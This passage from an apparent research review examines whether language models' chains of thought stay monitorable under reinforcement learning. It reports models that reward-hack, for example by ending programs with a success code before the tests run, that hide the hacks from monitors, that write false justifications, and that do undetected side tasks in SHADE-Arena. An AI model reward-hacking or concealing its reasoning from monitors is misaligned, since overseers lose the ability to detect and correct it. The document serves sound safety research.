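Reasoning can also be uninformative without a penalty. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for approving every Canadian loan applicant and rejecting every American, though they prompted it only to judge whether the applicant would repay. After training, its recommendations followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, almost the same as before training, usually in a summary of the application.

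The model instead adjusted its financial reasoning to fit the nationality. For a 65-year-old Canadian administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, it called the shortfall a minor concern. When the researchers changed only his nationality, to American, it called the same shortfall a sign of financial strain and rejected him.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's coding experiment, where a model rewarded only for results became more open about cheating as training went on. Arditi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Training can reinforce an admission only if the model sometimes makes one. A coding model sometimes writes that it will skip the tests, but a chat model trained to be inoffensive almost never says that it is rejecting someone for being American.

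They checked this idea with other rules, based on attributes such as age, education and income. Before training, they measured whether the model was right more or less often when its reasoning relied on the attribute. If it was right more often, training tended to make it cite the attribute more, and if it was right less often, to cite it less. The changes were modest in both directions.

The figures probably make the reasoning look more faithful than it was. Under a rule that approved only applicants who spent more than they earned, the model often cited income and expenses, and the judge credited it with openness. But the model described deficits as negligible and surpluses as dangerously small, a pattern that a judge reading one case at a time couldn't notice. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which also examined loan decisions, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised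 approvals by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses mentioned religion.

Arditi and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it used one small chat model. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, provide a larger test with three reasoning models, the biggest of which has 120 billion parameters. They rewarded behaviour that contradicted the instructions in each of three tasks:

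- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini over the one written by Anthropic's Claude.
- The prompt asked for a correct program, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

The trained models hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for control models that received the proper reward. A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. The intervention score, g-mean², averaged 0.13, about half the baseline score for guessing. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

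A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence of the problem, such as a draft of the faulty program. Removing the word limit from the prompt made little difference on average, so the failure does not depend on a direct conflict between instructions and reward. These models had no incentive to hide anything, and their reasoning continued to follow the prompt even though their output followed the reward.

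### Honest solutions that made a model hack more

An answer-only reward can also change behaviour through the reasoning it reinforces. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They prompted the model to pass every test, even by writing special cases, and it did so in 28% of attempts. They discarded all of those attempts and checked the remaining solutions with a judge and by hand.

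They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the 146 honest examples, but without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same type, the model hacked more than before. When they repeated the training with the original prompt left in, it hacked less.

The cause is probably the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. In half of the chains of thought, the model mentioned test cases, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, noticed that a test's expected result was wrong and considered a workaround, but wrote the correct function anyway. Training without the encouraging prompt taught the model to raise such ideas on its own, and on new problems it sometimes acted on them.

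The study used imitation, not reinforcement learning, though both make every token of a successful attempt more likely. It also depended on swapping the prompt, which the researchers say is almost certainly not why current leading models hack. They trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, in case these carried a subtler trace of the original prompt that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, hacking ended up higher than after training with the original prompt left in. The researchers did not train on the solutions alone, without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

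Yan and Hewitt use a similar swap to make reasoning more informative. They show a language model some attempts with their rewards and ask it to describe what gets rewarded. In a new training run, they add this description to the prompt for half of the attempts, but compute the update as if it were absent. The model learns to state the real objective even without the description, as in "We need to produce buggy solution". The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, while hacking fell slightly, from 87% to 79%. False alarms also increased, including for some control models that were behaving properly.

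Before reinforcement learning begins, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train a model to acknowledge when hints in the prompt influence it (*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). This fits the explanation from the loan study, because if a model already makes such admissions, reinforcement learning can reinforce them. Yan and Hewitt point out that this approach requires knowing in advance what kind of hack to expect, whereas their own method infers it from the rewards.

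### Text that no longer does any work

The loan model's financial arguments might be a disguise, or they might be left over from earlier in training. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that many chains of thought contain text that once accompanied high rewards but no longer helps the model. He calls this text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

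Early in training, the loan model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after writing about their stable jobs. The reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the remarks about jobs. Meanwhile, the model learns to use the nationality on the application directly. It then no longer needs the remarks, but they stay because removing them wouldn't increase the reward. Biddulph expects a penalty on length to remove most such text, but warns that it could also encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

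At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained loan model answer without writing any reasoning. It still followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for an analysis. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with the first prompt and about 63% with the second. Biddulph's conclusion that the reasoning was mostly vestigial is therefore too strong. As he suggests, the unfamiliar format may explain some of the loss, but the test can't show how much.

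An earlier test suggests the opposite. Arditi and colleagues kept the model's written reasoning, switched the nationality in the application and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its written reasoning. One commenter on the loan study suggested that the model decides first, writes a justification, and then reads its decision back from the justification because that is easy. That would also explain why the model can often follow the rule without writing anything. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue, only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same. The model can evidently use the nationality again when it rewrites part of the reasoning.

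Reasoning can be both vestigial, meaning the model doesn't need it to produce its answer, and obfuscated, meaning it hides what the model is doing from a reader. Another commenter described a model that filed expense claims, earned more reward for larger claims and lost reward for openly planning to lie. The model learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted that reasoning.

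Researchers therefore need two kinds of test to tell them apart. The first is to delete or scramble the text. If the behaviour survives, the text had little effect on it, but a drop in performance is harder to interpret because the model has never had to work without its usual text. The second, which tests for obfuscation, requires an independent count of the behaviour and a comparison run without the penalty, as in OpenAI's experiment. If the behaviour continues but mentions of it fall only in the penalized run, the penalty has caused obfuscation. The loan model doesn't meet this second standard for obfuscation, since it faced no penalty and had not been open about nationality in the first place.

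OpenAI's penalized coding model is harder to classify. It wrote long, apparently sincere attempts to fix the program and then tampered with the tests. Biddulph first thought the attempts were there to satisfy the monitor. He later came to see them as vestigial, because the model's earliest hacks that it didn't mention would have followed failed honest attempts, and training reinforced the two together. He suggests examining how the reasoning changed during training. A developer could also remove the attempts from finished transcripts and run the monitor again. If it flagged many more transcripts, the attempts were helping to hide the cheating, even if they began as leftovers.

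## Does ordinary training on correct answers make reasoning less readable?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science usually rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. When researchers track monitorability during this training, it mostly rises at first, then levels off or falls slightly. The reasoning stays in recognizable English, though it may lose some small words. A more serious problem is that a model can keep writing clear prose that has little to do with how it gets its answers.

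### An early rise, then a plateau

For its December 2025 study, OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments and tracked monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose over the first steps and then changed little. The researchers had reasons to expect a decline, since a limit on thinking time encourages a model to write less and noise in the gradient could make its writing drift. Neither effect materially reduced monitorability in these two runs, but OpenAI does not rule out a decline in much larger ones.

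Anthropic's researchers hoped that training on harder tasks would make models mention planted hints much more often. They had noticed that models seldom used their unfaithful chains of thought to reach an answer, and they reasoned that harder tasks would make a model depend on its written steps. To test this, they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only outcomes.

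The rate at which the model acknowledged hints rose by 63% from its starting level on one set of questions and by 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even with much more training. If the increases are listed in the same order as the final rates, the starting rates were about 17% and 14%, and the share of hints the model left out on MMLU fell from about five in six to nearly three in four.

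Xiong and colleagues found a similar curve in two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained for 800 steps with rewards for accuracy and format. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds below | +0.15 | +0.09 |
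| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score in the period, so lucky measurements inflate it. The second column starts from that inflated peak, which makes later training look less useful than it was. Some of the contrast between the columns would therefore appear even if monitorability only fluctuated. Still, the general pattern matches what the two companies saw.

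The choice of training data strongly affected monitorability. Training on science problems made the 4-billion-parameter model slightly less monitorable on science, but much less monitorable on code and on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anwar and colleagues also saw monitorability fall in a model that they rewarded only for task performance.

The most helpful data were instruction-following tasks, where the prompt sets constraints that a program can check. When Xiong and colleagues trained the larger model for 600 steps on the other subjects and then 600 on these tasks, its best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for a model trained only on the other subjects. The smaller model's scores were 0.566 and 0.420. The comparison somewhat favors the models with the extra stage, because they trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. Training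 on instruction following alone also made the smaller model considerably less capable.

Training on harder problems did not help as Anthropic had hoped. The smaller model scored 0.39 after 400 steps on mathematics problems that it could already solve at least half the time, but only 0.21 after the same amount of training on problems that it usually failed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that rarely succeeds gets too little reward to settle into consistent ways of reasoning. Their models were also less monitorable when tested on larger logic puzzles, and Anthropic's were less faithful on harder questions.

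### What the improvement consists of

A model may become easier to monitor because it has settled on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that better monitorability tended to accompany lower entropy, meaning more predictable responses. On medical questions, the correlation between monitorability and entropy was −0.82 for the smaller model.

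Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. In the more monitorable versions of a model, the reasoning and the answer both drew more on the prompt, but the answer drew less on the reasoning. Most of these tests plant a hint in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt could score well even if its reasoning doesn't determine its answer. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

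As a check, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a draft of reasoning and looked at whether the model's answer changed too. Versions of the larger model that scored well on the hint tests also tended to follow the altered drafts. The link was less consistent for the smaller model outside mathematics. These results are partly reassuring, but only for models that had learned to reason at length before the experiment began.

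### Better answers without the reasoning

Models without that preparation can improve at a task while their reasoning contributes less. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained ordinary chat models on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for correctness. To see whether a model was using its text, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the full text of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

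$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of its reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second half. The score is then about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms. If the probability is close to 0.9 before the model writes anything and stays there, the score is close to zero.

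A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the text is complete enough for someone else to use. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix task, for example, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan of the operations while accuracy rose. But on a geometry task, the model began writing out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, and both measures improved.

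Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures were low after the original training, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned, or better, so the written reasoning had contributed little to the gains. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The sufficiency test is stricter than a monitor's job in one respect, because a monitor can normally see the question and so can follow a phrase like "rotate the matrix above", which means nothing without it. The low causal importance of the written reasoning is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that the model didn't need to write out its reasoning for these puzzles. It may need to for misbehaviour that takes long planning.

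How informative the reasoning was before reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference between Yu and colleagues' results and Xiong and colleagues'. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks on which the reasoning was informative at the start tended to be those on which it was informative at the end, with a correlation of 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance. Briefly training the model to imitate good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and reinforcement learning then raised them further. The loan study in the previous section also suggested that the starting point matters.

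### Longer thinking and larger models

OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable. Xiong and colleagues found that raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, and they suggest that the extra room encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI varied how long finished models thought, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. The result from Xiong and colleagues also comes from only one small model trained on mathematics.

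A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to work something out without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. At equal capability, the smaller models were easier to monitor. OpenAI's second "monitorability tax" is the drawback of choosing a smaller model that reasons at length. Each model was trained only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably didn't fit the trend. Still, the result suggests that monitorability could decline as companies build larger models, even if reinforcement learning leaves it unchanged.

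A follow-up question can recover some of what a model leaves out. OpenAI's researchers asked a model a further question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. Detection improved, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor was given the model's reply to the question but not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

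### Clipped and ungrammatical reasoning

None of these scores directly measures whether the text is grammatical or pleasant to read. One of OpenAI's coding models from early 2025 wrote notes such as "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The model had dropped many common words, but a programmer could still follow the meaning.

An outcome reward doesn't directly encourage a model to drop words, but a limit on length does, because leaving out "the" and "is" can make room for more useful steps in the same number of tokens. The habit may also predate reinforcement learning. One user of Llama 405B, a large open model, reports that the version trained only to predict text drops words in the same way.

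Missing articles, such as "the", make reasoning only slightly harder for a monitor to understand. The unclear phrases that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning are a bigger problem. But Astra differs from earlier models in more than its reinforcement learning, including a reported change in design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on correct answers.

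### Readable reasoning beside a silent hack

An outcome reward can teach a model the wrong behavior if its grader is flawed. In another part of Anthropic's study, researchers deliberately rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases. No grader had penalized them for admitting this, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted it less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

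The KL penalty, a common safeguard against strange language, can make such silence more likely. It penalizes a model for drifting from the original model, and LaTRO also used it. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, three UK AISI researchers, came across the effect in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were reproducing an Anthropic study of whether models that learn to hack their rewards go on to misbehave in other ways. They trained open models on programming problems that the models could almost never solve honestly. Three exploits would make the tests pass anyway. One of them ended the program with a success code before any test ran. The prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests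 earned four points and correct formatting earned one, and the content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

The models learned to hack under most settings. Without a KL penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model usually described the hack in its reasoning. With the penalty, it wrote about solving the problem properly and then submitted a hack. The same thing happened in a similar pair of runs with a smaller Olmo model, even though the prompt stressed that the reasoning must match the output.

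Golechha and colleagues initially had too few runs to claim that the penalty was the cause. In a follow-up that June, UK AISI trained the larger Olmo model with three random seeds and saw the difference consistently. In a single pair of runs with a Qwen model of the same size, the reasoning failed to match the output about 70% of the time without the penalty and almost always with it.

The penalty works like a small reasoning reward, because it lowers the score of text that the original model would rarely have written. For example, the original model might have announced an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, while the trained model does so half the time. At the penalty strength UK AISI used, $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty would lower the announcement's score by $0.02\times\ln 5{,}000$, or about 0.17 points.

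The 0.17 is small compared with the four points for passing the tests, but it is the only difference in reward if the hack works whether or not the model mentions it. If the model has to reason in writing to find the hack, leaving that reasoning out would also lose it the four points, so the outcome reward should keep the reasoning visible.

UK AISI considers this the most likely explanation. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the submitted code and not to the reasoning, the rate of mismatch roughly halved. The remaining mismatch may come from spillover, or from the model's existing tendency to write as if it were solving problems honestly. The larger Olmo model again hacked without mentioning it in another of Golechha and colleagues' setups, which apparently had no KL penalty, so the penalty is not the only cause.

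The same thing could happen in commercial training, but nobody outside the companies can say how often. The models would need an exploit that they can carry out without written reasoning, and such exploits exist. Anthropic had found all three of these hacks in its own training environments. When UK AISI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits in several test environments without reasoning first, they almost always could. Open developers such as DeepSeek and Kimi use a KL penalty or something close to it, while the leading closed companies do not publish whether they do. The experiment was unusually favourable to silent hacking, because the same three exploits worked on every problem and a model could memorize them.

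UK AISI found that models that hacked openly later showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on other tests as models that hacked silently, which complicates the case for removing the penalty. Writing out the intention to cheat may lead a model to apply it more widely. But Golechha and colleagues had earlier noted that misalignment may instead be harder to detect in models whose reasoning no longer matches what they do.

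### Can models choose what their reasoning contains?

In all the cases so far, training changed the reasoning without requiring the model to act deliberately. A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose, if it could. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tests whether models can do this. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from established benchmarks and added an instruction about the chain of thought to each, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words related to the problem. They measured controllability as the share of attempts in which the reasoning followed the instruction.

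Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised it more, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that thought for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also appeared to reduce control. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

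By November the outlook had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. OpenAI takes this and its other findings as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The March finding about reinforcement learning comes from tracking one open model with 7 billion parameters as it trained on mathematics. The November study covers several stages of a model's development, including training on data written by other models. It claims that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, which is compatible with controllability falling in some runs.

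The content of the training may account for the difference. Training that rewards only solving mathematics problems doesn't reward following style instructions, and may make a model worse at it. A broader mix of tasks could reward following instructions carefully, and that skill might extend to the chain of thought. Training on examples written by a model with good control could also pass on the ability. These explanations are conjecture, and OpenAI said in March that it did not yet understand why controllability was so low.

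Astra's compliance rate of 93% is far above the March range, although the mix of tasks may differ. The 15.4% was also not the maximum across all models at the time. Cheng pointed out in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the benchmark, had stronger control than any current model, and that nobody had known.

### Why controllability is only a proxy

Controllability measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, while monitorability depends on what the model writes when it misbehaves. Writing in lowercase and planning a fraud while appearing to discuss something else are very different skills, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. OpenAI says an ideal test would use models that pursue harmful goals on their own and check whether they can keep those goals out of their reasoning.

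Low controllability therefore doesn't guarantee that monitoring works. The Olmo models with a KL penalty came to leave hacking out of their reasoning because training had gradually favoured text that didn't mention it. This happened without anyone asking them to, so it didn't depend on their being able to do it on request. OpenAI warns that direct pressure on the chain of thought could reduce monitorability even while controllability stays low.

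High controllability does not prove that monitoring has failed either, because controllability and monitorability could rise together. Xiong and colleagues got their best monitorability scores from training on instructions, which one would also expect to improve controllability. They did not measure controllability, so whether the two rise together remains untested.

However, a high score removes one reason for confidence. When models could hardly alter their reasoning on request, a developer could argue that they would also struggle to disguise a plan. If a model complies most of the time, the developer needs evidence that it isn't inclined to hide anything, which is much harder to get.

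OpenAI's November study uses a second proxy, how much a model can do without a chain of thought. This ability grows as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, before any reinforcement learning, and some architectural changes increase it further. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence for the same relationship and urges every leading company to publish its own figures. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning can also misbehave in more ways without writing it out, even if its reward has never discouraged openness.

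Tests of finished models can't separate these causes, but they indicate the overall direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The institute tracks these properties when it tests leading models before release.

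## How much pressure does it take? Released models whose reasoning was graded by accident

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had accidentally read some of their models' reasoning during training. The affected share of training ranged from a fraction of a percent to about 8%. OpenAI found no sign of harm, and its evidence makes a large effect unlikely. But a model could have stopped making rare, important remarks without the tests showing it. Anthropic repeatedly found more exposure than it had known about, and by one account it now believes the exposure made one of its models harder to monitor.

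### What Anthropic found

Anthropic disclosed in *Alignment Risk Update*, its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that its reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). A technical error caused this in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

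Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Opus 4, a 2025 model, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

By August the company had found more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes its new estimates of the share of episodes affected:

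| Model | Episodes in which the reward calculation could use the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mowshowitz describes these figures as lower bounds. According to a news item carried by Webull, a trading platform, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed before it discovered others.

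The August estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April. The two figures may count different things, since the August estimates appear to cover only episodes that Anthropic later used for training. In his review for Redwood Research, Shlegeris also applied the 8% to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic gave that figure in its report on Mythos Preview, and its later estimate for Opus 4.6 is 0.2%.

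A percentage of all training also doesn't show how concentrated the exposure was. If office tasks make up 3% of a model's training and the grader reads the reasoning in every one of them, the model is under full pressure on office tasks and none elsewhere. This could still weaken a monitor on other tasks if concealment spreads to them, and the experiments with small Qwen models suggest that it can spread.

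### Would these graders have reacted?

Access to the reasoning may not change a grader's scores. If the grader gives an answer the same score whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning reward is zero and the exposure has no effect on training.

One reader of the April disclosure argued that this was likely, because success in computer use, office work and science problems depends on whether the model completed the task, so the grader would have had no reason to consider the model's reasoning. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a developer might well tell a grader to apply the developer's general standards of conduct, which would penalize a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader told to judge only task completion might mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat.

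Anthropic supplied a detail that favours the second reader. In some cases the reward code included preference models, networks trained to predict which response people would prefer. A preference model's score can depend on anything in the text it receives. In the August passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also wrote that the exposure had influenced the training signal, but did not say by how much or in which direction.

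Grading a model's chain of thought can teach it to hide things, but this depends on what the grader rewards. Suppose a program marks an answer to 17 × 24 as correct if "408" appears anywhere in the transcript. If the program can see the chain of thought, the model can earn the reward by listing many candidate answers there. This would fill the reasoning with guesses, but it wouldn't discourage the model from admitting anything.

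### What changed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main evidence of a change comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a side task without being detected. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its reasoning. On a second test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

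In April Anthropic was uncertain whether the exposure had contributed, but thought it plausible. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

The SHADE-Arena result can't establish this on its own. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, and a more capable model might keep secrets better even without pressure on its reasoning. A second training run without the exposure would separate the two explanations, but would be very expensive for a model of this size.

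Another test gives some reassurance about hidden codes. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it was not relying on the exact wording, at least in mathematics. The test can't detect remarks that the model has stopped writing, because there is nothing to paraphrase.

How much the damage matters depends on what a company uses the reasoning for. Anthropic wrote in April that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. Anthropic instead relied on the weaker claim that a model can't do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic without writing about it. This claim would still mostly hold if graders discouraged optional remarks.

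The exposure is more directly relevant to the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that part of the evidence is how poorly the models keep things out of their chains of thought, and that Anthropic accepts that several later claims depend on the first.

OpenAI has more at stake because it treats monitorability as central to its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and has relied on chains of thought to make its models monitorable.

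### OpenAI's investigation

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it too had accidentally graded its models' reasoning. Some outside researchers had recently praised the company for apparently keeping its graders away from the reasoning, which shows how little outsiders can tell from a model's behaviour. OpenAI found the problem by running its new detection system on past training runs.

The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's samples. OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence that this had done little harm.

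It first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. Any effect of the reasoning on the scores was no larger than the effect of slightly rewording the grader's prompt.

OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected. A rerun is more convincing because many other things change during a single run and could offset a decline.

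Finally, OpenAI deliberately let graders influence the reasoning in varying amounts and looked for changes. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The amounts tested did not noticeably change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Shlegeris estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. He thought it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the training had taught them to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

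### An effect too small to measure

Comparing graders can miss a small effect. Suppose two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree on 3% of samples because their prompts differ. If letting one of them see it changes another 1% of the verdicts, the disagreement rises to 4%. Shlegeris argued that the published comparison was not sensitive enough to rule out such a small effect.

Larger samples would help. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing 3% from 4% takes about 5,000 samples for each pair of graders, and distinguishing 3% from 3.1% takes about 460,000. But OpenAI would also need to test many prompts, because disagreement might be 2% with one pair of prompts and 4% with another, however many samples it collects.

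Shlegeris therefore suggested that OpenAI instead average the scores over several prompts, take the difference between graders with and without access to the reasoning, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. The spread of this difference matters more than its average, because the danger comes from a difference that depends on what the model wrote. If access lowered every score by one point, the baseline would cancel the change and training would proceed as before.

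Even a very small effect might matter in a very large run. Shlegeris guessed that training GPT-5.4 Thinking could have involved ten trillion tokens. If the exposed graders scored 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of those cases, the affected text would amount to

$$10^{13}\times0.015\times0.01=1.5\times10^{9}\ \text{tokens}.$$

He thought 1.5 billion tokens was plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any study had used to measure how quickly such training damages monitorability. He meant the figure as an upper limit, since he assumed that the 1.5% applied to the whole run and that every changed verdict went from the lowest score to the highest. OpenAI has not published the true size of the run.

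### Does weak pressure add up?

This argument assumes that pressure accumulates in proportion to its strength. In Shlegeris's version, if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on a billion samples should change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 samples where the reasoning accounts for all of it.

The score-function estimator gives some support for this. Write the reward as $R_{\text{task}}+\epsilon\,s(z)$, where $s(z)$ is the grader's reaction to the chain of thought and $\epsilon$ is its strength. The gradient is then

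$$\nabla_\theta J=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}]+\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s(z)].$$

The second term is proportional to $\epsilon$, so if the learning rate is small and the gradient stays about the same, the total push after $N$ samples is proportional to $\epsilon N$.

Sampling noise grows more slowly, with the square root of $N$, so a small experiment can miss a bias that dominates a large run. Suppose each sample pushes the model 0.001 units towards silence, and noise moves it about 1 unit in a random direction. After 10,000 samples, the push adds up to 10 units and the noise to about 100, so an experiment of that size would probably not detect the push. After 100 million samples, the push adds up to 100,000 units and the noise to about 10,000.

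Real training can depart from this rule in either direction. Something may pull the model back, such as a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model makes a certain remark in 0.1% of its attempts, and exposed graders deduct a full point for it in 1.5% of samples. The average cost of the remark is then 0.015 points. With a KL penalty of strength 0.02, as in the UK AISI experiments, the remark becomes about half as common and then declines no further, because the two pressures balance:

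$$\frac{m}{1-m}=\frac{m_0}{1-m_0}\,e^{-0.015/0.02}\approx0.47\,\frac{m_0}{1-m_0}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the original rate of the remark and $m$ is the final rate. Without the KL penalty, or some other reward for making the remark, the rate would keep falling as long as training continued.

GRPO, by contrast, can strengthen weak pressure, because it scales up a small deduction when all the attempts in a group complete the task equally well. Neither company has disclosed enough about its methods for outsiders to calculate which effect was larger.

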